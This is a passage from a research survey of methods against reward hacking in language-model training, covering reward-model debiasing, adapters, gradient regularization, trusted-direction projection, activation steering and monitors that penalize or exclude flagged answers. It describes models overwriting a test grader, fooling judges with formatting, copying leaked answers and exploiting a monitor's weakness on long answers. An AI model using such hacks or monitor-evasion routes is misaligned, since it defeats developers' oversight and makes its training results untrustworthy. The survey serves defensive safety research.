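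In one test, they added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked which label each reward model preferred. A good reward model should prefer high confidence mainly on questions where it can identify the right answer. For three of the models, the table gives the correlation between preferring high confidence and being able to identify the right answer, before and after they removed the directions linked to confidence.

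| Reward model | Before | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal doubled the correlation in the first model and more than halved it in the other two. The first model's preference for confidence was mostly an error, but the other two were already using confidence fairly sensibly, and full removal took away useful information.

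Sycophancy was harder to remove. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Deleting a direction for agreement could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right.

Developers can also overcorrect by filtering the training data. *Patterning in Practice* reports that one team kept 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million, and the reward models trained on them were unusually robust to length and formatting. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models trained on filtered data penalized long answers, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Deleting the length direction reduced this error and raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems.

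### Does another feature take its place?

Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on their corrected rewards, so they could not observe what a policy would exploit next. Several of the same researchers studied this in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the score from a frozen Skywork reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated each run with four random seeds.

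| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers dropped when a user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the larger penalty, the policy became more confident and got more trivia questions wrong. Sycophancy (last row) did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected training pressure from length to confidence.

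The penalty clearly did harm, since training without it left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged. It is less certain that reward hacking moved from length to confidence. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, so there was little length hacking to replace, and the larger penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The four-point rise in confidence also doesn't explain the 15-point loss of accuracy. Hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them even if the reward model scores hedged and confident answers equally. Fein and colleagues' tests suggest that it doesn't, because all five of their reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones. Both effects probably contributed to the rise in confidence, and a run with the length penalty but no reward model would help to separate them.

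A simple calculation in the same paper shows when one feature should replace another. Suppose answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. The proxy adds up all three, and the true reward is quality alone. If the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve, with no correlation between confidence and quality, removing length from the proxy changes the best policy's average for either remaining feature by

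$$-\frac{\rho}{\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length under the reference policy. Features that go with short answers therefore increase, and features that go with long answers decrease. With $\beta = 2$, a correlation of −0.4 between length and confidence raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations. If longer answers also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, quality falls by 0.25.

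The same correction can therefore succeed with one starting policy and fail with another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers can distinguish these cases, even with access to the true reward, because the answers and their scores are the same in each case. They recommend optimizing a policy against the reward before and after the correction, then comparing the results on true reward and a list of other features. This can detect substitution only among the listed features. They also define substitution broadly, counting any change in another irrelevant feature, including a decrease, if true reward does not improve.

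The calculation suggests that penalizing length could encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. The training experiment did not show the predicted increase, but it measured how often models gave up a correct answer when a user objected, which is a different kind of sycophancy.

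They also retested a published correction for length bias that adjusts scores after training. On one set of prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models penalized length after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. ODIN's accuracy figures point to the same weakness in measuring correlation across prompts.

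Researchers have rarely checked for substitution. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule it out. Twelve showed that the resulting policy improved but did not track a stated list of other features. None of the 30 measured the policy's expressed confidence.

Some recent methods address several features at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses formatting features inside an existing reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests its reward model for both length bias and sycophantic phrasing. Covering more features leaves a policy fewer substitutes, but the policy can still exploit any feature left off the list, as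 with the incomplete lists of attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs.

### Reading the reward from a frozen model

Designers can build a reward that reads only the features they choose, instead of removing unwanted features from a broad reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

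The researchers used probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from a language model's internal activity. If a probe read the policy's own activity, training could alter that activity to improve the probe's score without making the answers more accurate. The researchers therefore ran the policy's text through a frozen copy of the starting model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, and applied the probes to the copy's activity, so training could affect the scores only by changing the text.

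Training worked as follows:

1. The policy answers a factual question at length. One probe marks the individual claims and another estimates whether each is false.
2. In a separate context, the policy chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct each suspicious claim, and writes a response.
3. The frozen copy reads the response, and a further probe estimates the probability that it fixed the error. This probe learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search.
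4. The reward is that probability multiplied by scores for readability and relevance, which the frozen model also supplies.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It generated 32 candidate responses to each suspicious claim and used the probes to choose among them. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the policy writing fewer false claims. Another 13 came from resolving errors, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while the policy was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so training on the reward explains only part of the improvement.

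Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps cost about \$3,800, compared with an estimated \$344,000 for having Gemini check every response.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether other problems had replaced the hallucinations. A policy could avoid hallucinations by saying less, but the trained policy made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, which suggests a little more caution. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs without inserted corrections, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, so overall quality does not seem to have fallen. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

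These checks cover more than those in most of the length studies, but Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final judgements. The policy could have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, and the evaluation would have counted the result as a success. The researchers audited the labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

A frozen copy prevents the policy from altering the probe's input directly, but the policy can still write text that misleads the probe. Ordinary reward models are also usually frozen while the policy trains, and policies still exploit them through text alone. Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe reading existing features can learn far fewer wrong rules than a full reward model. They found no sign that the policy had learned to evade the probes, but acknowledge that it might with further optimization.

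## Experiments that limit the size or direction of updates

Freezing the network that computes a reward still lets training change the policy's weights in any way that raises the score. Designers can limit these changes by keeping the policy close to its starting point, training only a few weights, or letting the weights move only in chosen directions. The proofs about restricted policies suggest that having few trainable weights does not by itself rule out a hack, but experiments can show whether it makes hacks harder to learn.

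### How far a policy can move before true reward falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion weights, called the gold model, in place of people's judgements, which are too expensive to collect throughout training. The researchers treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict those labels. They then optimized against one of these proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

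As optimization continued, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors take over, and it was smaller for larger proxies. Under the reinforcement learning formula, true reward peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. It is back at its starting level once $d$ is about 2.7 times as large, which means about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

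Policies trained with a KL penalty had about the same gold score at a given KL divergence as policies trained without one. The penalty only made training settle earlier, which had the same effect as stopping early. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be very sensitive to training settings.

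The policy's size made little difference either. A policy with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for similar gains. Some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting either reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal, as the proofs about heavy-tailed errors show.

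Gao and colleagues did not measure human preferences, so their curves leave out any error that the gold model shares with the proxies. They also did not freeze part of the policy or count different kinds of hack. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their scaling law also accounts for the amount of preference data and fits the results closely, but they still used a model to measure true reward.

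A tight limit may also favour the simplest hacks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that true performance also rose and then fell in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop true performance from falling and may have made the problem worse.

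### An adapter in place of a KL penalty

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, tested whether an adapter could replace the KL penalty in RLHF. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, through a rank-8 LoRA adapter with about 0.2% as many weights as the model. Other language models compared the trained model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The researchers also measured the share of correct facts in the trained model's short biographies.

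| Training | Win rate | Correct facts | Biography length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 39.7% | 121 |
| All weights, with KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 248 |
| Adapter, with KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 171 |
| Adapter, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 218 |

Removing the penalty did not lower the adapter's win rate, and the adapter preserved accuracy better than full training did. Sun and colleagues suggest that freezing most of the model already restrains the policy.

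They could not test this properly because they lacked the hardware to train every weight without a penalty. Full training might have done just as well without one. The model fully trained with the penalty was a public release trained for fewer steps, so that comparison is also approximate.

The adapter still allowed the policy to change substantially. Without the penalty, KL divergence grew to about six times its level under the standard penalty, and biographies became 80% longer than before reinforcement learning. Across the adapter runs, win rates dropped significantly once the divergence passed about 0.12 nats per token. Sun and colleagues measured true reward only by the judges' preferences and the check on facts. Language models that judge answers may share the reward model's bias toward length, so we can't tell from the win rates how much of the improvement was hacking.

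### Looking for places where the reward is accurate

Ackermann and colleagues limit neither the distance a policy travels nor the number of weights it trains. Their method, gradient regularization, steers training away from places where the proxy reward changes sharply. If $\tilde J(\theta)$ is the expected proxy reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, the method maximizes

$$\tilde J(\theta) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \tilde J(\theta)\big\|^2.$$

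The second term penalizes steep slopes, so training tends to settle on broad, flat peaks. The algorithm estimates the effect of this term by taking a tiny trial step along the gradient and recomputing the gradient on the same answers. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

Flatness matters because the true reward should rarely change much between nearly identical answers. Suppose a language model that grades mathematics gives a wrong answer 1 out of 5, but gives the same answer 5 out of 5 when it has odd brackets around it. Both versions are equally wrong, so at least one of the scores must be badly off. A policy is therefore in a region where the proxy is inaccurate if small changes to its answers change the proxy reward this sharply.

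Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound. Take pairs of answers that a policy gives to the same prompt. Let $P$ be the share of pairs that are nearly identical but whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, and suppose that the true rewards of nearly identical answers differ by at most $\ell < K$. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the reward model's loss on the policy's answers exceeds the loss of a perfect reward model by at least

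$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(\ell)\big)^2\,P.$$

If $K = 2$, $\ell = 0.1$ and a tenth of the pairs are like this, the excess is at least 0.025, compared with a total loss of 0.69 from random guessing. Inferring flat peaks in answer space from flat peaks in weight space assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed, which is not true of text.

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty on both learned and rule-based rewards. The chat figure in the table is a win rate against reference answers, and the other figures are accuracy on grade-school mathematics. The researchers tuned the strength of each method.

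| Task and model | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Qwen2.5-3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a language model as judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics with a language model as judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with a rule-based check, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

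Although the judge could see the correct answer, policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. In unrestrained training, this reduced the larger model's accuracy to almost zero. In the last row, the KL penalty lowered accuracy while gradient regularization raised it, so the new method does more than slow learning. In the chat task, the KL penalty also beat unrestrained training, even though the researchers stopped both runs early. That conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty only acts like early stopping.

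Another experiment suggests that how a policy moves away from its starting point matters, as well as how far it moves. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one, which lets the policy drift further in total. In theory, the best policy after $i$ rounds of this is the same as under a single penalty with strength $\beta/i$, but no single $\beta$ did as well in practice. For a model with 1 billion weights, the resets raised the win rate on a summarizing task from 62.2% to 78.1%. Late in each round, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers.

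Their main caveat is that a flat peak in the proxy reward can still be wrong. They know of no proxy reward with such peaks, but the coding agent's test reward seems to have one. Changing a single character can break an honest fix, whereas a test overwritten to always return "True" passes whatever the code does. Once every sampled patch overwrites the test, the gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect. Gradient regularization might therefore steer training toward this hack rather than the honest solution.

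### Projecting updates onto trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction in which training can change a model's weights. They first compared a training run in which the model hacked its reward with one in which it did not. For each weight matrix, they found the main direction of change at steps 20 and 80 and measured the similarity between the two, where 1 means identical. The average similarity was around 0.8 in the run without hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in the run with hacking. In some layers of the hacking model, it fell below 0.1, meaning the two directions were almost unrelated.

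This pattern suggested keeping training on the course that honest learning takes. The method has four steps:

1. Train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and record the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$.
2. Break that change into simple parts, $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, in order of size. Each $u_i$ is a direction in the matrix's output, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change along it.
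3. Keep the $K$ largest parts and give each direction the weight $\alpha_i = \sigma_i / \sum_{j=1}^K \sigma_j$.
4. During reinforcement learning, replace each gradient $G$ with its weighted projection onto these directions:

$$G_{\text{trusted}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\, u_i u_i^\top G.$$

Suppose a gradient would move the weights 3 units in an honest direction and 4 units in a perpendicular hacking direction. Projecting the gradient onto the honest direction leaves a move of 3 units with no hacking. But a direction estimated from data will be slightly off, say with a component of 0.96 along the honest direction and 0.28 along the hacking direction. Projecting onto this estimate moves the weights 3.84 units toward honest behaviour and 1.12 toward hacking. If the gradient stayed the same, the model would still learn the hack, but it would take about 3.6 times as long.

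Deng and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let a model earn reward without solving them. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 problems, with the same small KL penalty in every run, and measured true reward after removing the loophole. They compared the method with others including sharpness-aware minimization, which also favours flat peaks.

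| Training | Best true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within about 50 steps, and after two epochs (two passes through the problems) the model could not solve any problems without the loophole. The methods that favour flat peaks delayed this only briefly, possibly because a shortcut that works on every problem also forms a flat peak.

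With trusted directions, true reward stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 after two epochs. However, the batch sizes imply that two epochs took only about 190 steps, and the runs at ranks 5 and 10 entered the hacking regime at about step 200. The last column therefore shows those two runs shortly before they began hacking. The rank-1 run did not reach the hacking regime in 400 steps, so it is the only one that may have done more than delay hacking.

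The method needs clean examples, which designers may not have for the tasks where they worry most about hacking. Even a few hacks among the examples could add a hacking direction to the trusted set. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, models learned to hack after fine-tuning on data with about 1.2% hacks.

Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary. It covers one model and one loophole, and a direction that excludes one shortcut might allow another. They compared trusted directions with other training methods but not with random directions of the same rank. Any projection discards part of the gradient, so some of the delay could come from slower learning. The stable true reward is evidence against a complete halt in learning, but the model may have gained most of its skill early.

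### Thirteen numbers in random directions

Evidence from tiny adapters makes that missing comparison important. In the 13-number adapter that Morris and colleagues used to raise a model's mathematics score from 76% to 91%, chance picks most of the directions. Their method changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the few strongest directions already in $W$, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. The directions are chosen without clean examples, but training on the reward still finds values of $v_i$ that work.

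Training a single number raised the score by about 4 percentage points, and training 120 numbers brought it to 95%. On six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the average improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights. Supervised training was much less efficient, scoring only 83% with 13 numbers, because the model has to imitate every detail of an example, whereas a reward only indicates which answers were right.

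Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to get within 5% of full training, so limiting that number may restrain the strongest models least. They studied only mathematics with exact answer checks and did not measure hacking, but at least one model has learned to hack its reward when only a rank-32 adapter was trained.

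*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used just 100 problems to train rank-32 adapters to imitate models that had been through reinforcement learning. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many weights as those models and matched their accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. Here too, a very small change was enough to reproduce what reinforcement learning had added to this skill.

A larger adapter doesn't necessarily change a model in more directions. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems with adapters of rank 1 to 256. Performance was broadly stable at low ranks, declined at 64 and collapsed at 128 and above. The collapsed adapters concentrated their changes in relatively few directions, although their rank allowed many more. The experiment used one random seed and the same training settings at every rank, so different settings might have prevented the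 collapse.

Training can also leave every weight matrix unchanged and learn only a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to its internal activity at a given layer. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) matched the mathematics scores of fully trained models this way, though it cautions that other tasks may need more capacity. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers widely think such vectors amplify features the model already has.

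The result extends to image models. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), steering vectors trained on a frozen image generator gained more reward than two versions of the generator trained with reinforcement learning. People preferred the steered images to the original model's in 60% to 65% of comparisons, but rated them about equal to those from the two trained versions. The extra reward seems to have brought little visible improvement. Restricting training to a few vectors therefore did not stop the proxy reward from rising further than people's preferences did.

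### Steering only features that people can name

Random directions are hard to interpret. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, let training act only through features that people can label. They froze Gemma-2, an open Google model, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity in one layer into features, such as one for dashes or one for flattery. A small adapter read that activity and chose which features to strengthen or weaken. If $x$ is the original activity and $v$ the adapter's choice, the model continued with

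$$x + \text{Decoder}(v),$$

where the decoder translates features back into activity. The adapter typically changed 58 features at a time in the 9-billion-weight model. It learned from pairs of answers, with a loss that falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This loss is the proxy here, and lower is better.

The adapter mostly learned to change style. Switching off its control over features for formatting and punctuation raised the 9-billion-parameter model's loss from 2.46 to 3.21. Switching off its control over features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised the loss only to 2.67, even though there were about 1,000 more of these features.

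They then trained a new adapter that could not change the style features. The table compares it with the original model, a version with all its weights trained, and the first adapter. Win rates come from a language model's judgements of open-ended answers.

| Gemma-2-9B | Preference loss | Truthfulness test | Grade-school mathematics | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.09 | 61.0% | 75.7% | 34.7% |
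| All weights trained | 2.74 | 59.4% | 77.8% | – |
| Adapter, all features | 2.46 | 62.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adapter, no style features | 2.62 | 62.8% | 18.6% | 5.6% |

Limiting training to named features did not protect this model. The adapter scored better on the proxy than full training did, but it badly damaged the model's mathematical skill and its answers. The adapter was not always worse than full training, which also destroyed most of the mathematical skill in the 2-billion-parameter model.

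Ferrao and colleagues present the recovery without style features as evidence that style hacking caused much of the damage. That is fair, but the recovery was small, and much of the exploitation seems to have moved elsewhere. Without any style features, the new adapter still achieved about 96% of the first one's reduction in loss, while its win rate remained far below the original model's. It may have exploited other kinds of features, or style features that the automatic labels missed, since those labels agreed only moderately with human ones.

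The size of each change probably mattered too, because limiting which features training can use does not limit how much it can change them. The training objective had no KL penalty, and Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extreme values until they overwrote the meaning of the text.

Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks a concept more thoroughly. Designers find a direction $u$ of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, and during training they remove it from the model's internal activity $h$:

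$$h \leftarrow h - (u^\top h)\,u.$$

Later layers then receive no information along $u$, so training cannot reduce the loss by making them rely on it. Designers stop removing the direction when training ends, hoping that the model has learned the task without the concept. In Ferrao and colleagues' experiment, the adapter could not change the style features, but the rest of the model could still use them. Ablation also prevents that use. Designers must still identify the concept in advance, and training can still make the model rely on a related direction that they left in place.

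A direction found in advance is useful only if it still represents the same concept as training proceeds. *From Rebound to Remedy* tested this for three concepts, including taking shortcuts, by comparing directions from the original model with those from models trained with and without write access to the evaluator. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99 in every case (1 means identical directions). Learning to hack barely changed the directions, but this training gave the models no reason to evade monitoring.

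### Steering a finished model away from hacking

In October 2026, Meek, Cox and colleagues showed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* how much a single direction can matter in a finished model. Representation engineering means reading or changing a model's internal activity to influence its behaviour. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The model hacked 27% of these tasks and solved 75% of the original, solvable ones.

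They built one steering direction from labelled transcripts by comparing the model's activity when it decided to hack with its activity when it refused to. Comparing hacking with ordinary reasoning would have been less precise, because the model usually decides whether to hack just before it acts, and the difference would partly reflect that it was about to finish.

The researchers then capped activity along this direction. If $v$ is the direction, $p = v^\top h$ is the activity along it and $\tau$ is the cap, the model continues with

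$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\, p - \tau)\,v.$$

A cap of 3 lowers activity of 5 to 3 but doesn't change activity of 1, so it doesn't affect most ordinary reasoning.

Capping reduced hacking to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of solvable tasks that the model solved. The researchers also optimized another vector to make hacking sentences less likely and honest alternatives more likely. Adding it at every step of the model's reasoning reduced hacking to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the original tasks. Adding written principles against reward hacking to the prompt reduced hacking to 2%, but Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to weaken over long tasks.

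After the researchers adjusted the thresholds, the directions also reduced hacking on prompts that did not involve code. When the researchers pushed the model toward the hacking direction as it wrote short stories, its characters lied more often. The direction therefore seems to represent something broader than tricks for passing tests, and it may also affect behaviour that designers do not want to change.

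All of this took place after training, so the model was never trained with the restriction in place and could not have learned to work around it. Meek and colleagues avoided training against their monitor because capable models can learn to disguise their internal activity. If designers capped the same direction during reinforcement learning, the policy might learn to hack through another one. The study also covers only one model and one main set of coding tasks.

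### The number of directions or the choice of them

The number of trainable weights is a poor guide to whether a model will hack. Rank-1 projection fixes only the output direction of each matrix, so a matrix with 2,048 input columns still has 2,048 numbers to adjust. That is over 150 times as many as the 13 that Morris and colleagues trained in their whole model. Yet Deng and colleagues' model, trained with rank-1 projection, resisted its loophole for 400 steps, while training 13 numbers was enough for a large gain in reward on a similar kind of task. The Morris experiment had no known loophole, but training 13 numbers would probably also be enough to teach a model to copy a leaked answer.

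In Deng and colleagues' experiment, rank 1 delayed hacking longer than ranks 5 and 10, but this may not be because it used fewer directions. Each added direction came from a smaller and less stable part of the clean update, so the higher ranks had both more directions and less reliable ones. The experiment cannot separate these effects, but repeating it with random directions at each rank would help. If random rank-1 projection delayed hacking just as long while the model learned equally well, the number of directions would matter.

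The evidence so far suggests that the direction of updates matters more than their size. It also matters whether designers list the directions that training may use or those it may not. Trusted-direction projection works like a whitelist, so it can block hacks that nobody has thought of, provided that they need different changes from honest learning. Masking style features or ablating a concept blocks only what designers have found, and Ferrao and colleagues' adapter recovered nearly all of its proxy score by other means. The evidence for the whitelist still comes from only one loophole in a 3-billion-weight model, where it delayed hacking by only about 150 steps at ranks 5 and 10.

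## Experiments that choose which samples update which weights

Trusted-direction projection applies the same limit to every update, whether the answer behind it was honest or hacked. Designers who have a monitor can instead penalize flagged answers, leave them out of training, or let them update only weights that are later deleted.

### Penalizing or excluding flagged answers

In 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode programming exercises, using a rank-32 adapter. They told the model in the prompt that a function called "run_tests" would grade its solution, but not that the model could replace the real grader by defining its own function with that name.

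Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it hacked in 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the grader.

The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor. One subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. The other excluded flagged answers from the update and from the average reward. With a perfect monitor, which flagged every wrong solution that passed its own tests, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and exclusion to 0.9%. The models trained with these methods also both solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

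The remaining 0.9% is surprising because no hack ever contributed to an update. It seems to come from correct solutions that also overwrote the grader. The monitor did not count these as hacks, so they stayed in training and earned full reward, and the model overwrote the grader more and more often. When it did this on a problem it got wrong, the result was a hack.

An example shows why the penalty works against this habit. In the experiment, passing the tests earned 3 and correct formatting earned 0.5. Suppose the model gives four answers to a hard problem, all correctly formatted:

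| Answer | Advantage if training excludes the hack | Advantage if training penalizes the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, overwrites the grader | +2 | +2.25 |
| Wrong, overwrites the grader (the hack) | None | −0.75 |
| Wrong, leaves the grader alone (two answers) | −1 each | −0.75 each |

Answers that overwrite the grader have a total advantage of +2 with exclusion. The penalty lowers this to +1.5 because the hack itself counts against overwriting.

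### Monitors that make mistakes

Real monitors miss some hacks and flag some honest answers. Let $R$ be the extra reward that a hack earns over an honest failure, $d$ the chance that the monitor flags it, and $P$ the penalty. Ignoring changes in the group average, the average push toward hacking is

$$R - dP \;\text{ with a penalty}, \qquad (1-d)\,R \;\text{ with exclusion}.$$

A large enough penalty makes hacking worse than failing honestly. Exclusion can at best make hacking neutral, and only if the monitor never misses.

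To test imperfect monitors, the researchers randomly flipped 10% or 30% of the perfect monitor's labels. Penalties still reduced hacking more than exclusion did, but they interfered more with learning to program. With 10% of labels flipped, the hacking rate under the penalty averaged 15%, because one of the three runs learned the hack. In that run, $R$ and $P$ were both 3 and $d$ was 0.9, so a hack earned 0.3 more on average than an honest failure. With a penalty of 4, a hack would have earned 0.6 less than an honest failure, but the model would also have lost more reward whenever the monitor flagged an honest answer.

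The researchers then tried two monitors that designers could build in practice. One was a probe that read the original model's internal activity, and the other was Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the answers.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Penalty | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | About 80% | 0% hacking | One run of three learned to hack |
| Language model | About 50% | Still protected against hacking | Two runs of three learned to hack |

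A monitor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well it will work. The language model caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, so its low accuracy came largely from false alarms. These false alarms left the policy few opportunities to hack but significantly reduced how much it learned. The probe with a penalty also prevented hacking better than the randomly degraded monitor that was 90% accurate, perhaps because the probe detected early signs of hacking.

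Across all monitors, four runs with exclusion and one with a penalty ended with a hacking rate above 20%. At the same monitor accuracy, exclusion preserved about two percentage points more programming skill than the penalty did.

A policy can also learn to exploit a monitor that only excludes answers. In one run, the average answer grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the monitor, a language model, was much less accurate on long answers. It soon flagged nearly every answer, including honest ones. The few answers left in training were almost all hacks it had missed, and the policy learned from those.

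### Filtering by gradient or by forecast

An answer can look honest even though the model exploited a loophole to produce it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the updates that answers would cause. For each answer, the researchers use small adapters in five layers to compute the gradient that would make it more likely, then compress that gradient into a short list of numbers. An algorithm uses these numbers to sort the answers into two clusters. A reviewer reads 16 answers from the middle of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks.

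They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using math problems whose prompts contained the answer disguised as a problem number. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new answers and kept those that earned the reward. They then removed suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

| Training | True accuracy, mathematics | True accuracy, programming |
|---|---|---|
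| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on filtered answers | 37.1% | 23.3% |

The filter helped on both tasks but recovered only part of the lost skill. About 12% of the mathematics answers that passed it were still hacks. Khalifa and colleagues found that 1.2% was enough to prepare a model to hack, so further reinforcement learning with the same loophole would probably bring the hacking back.

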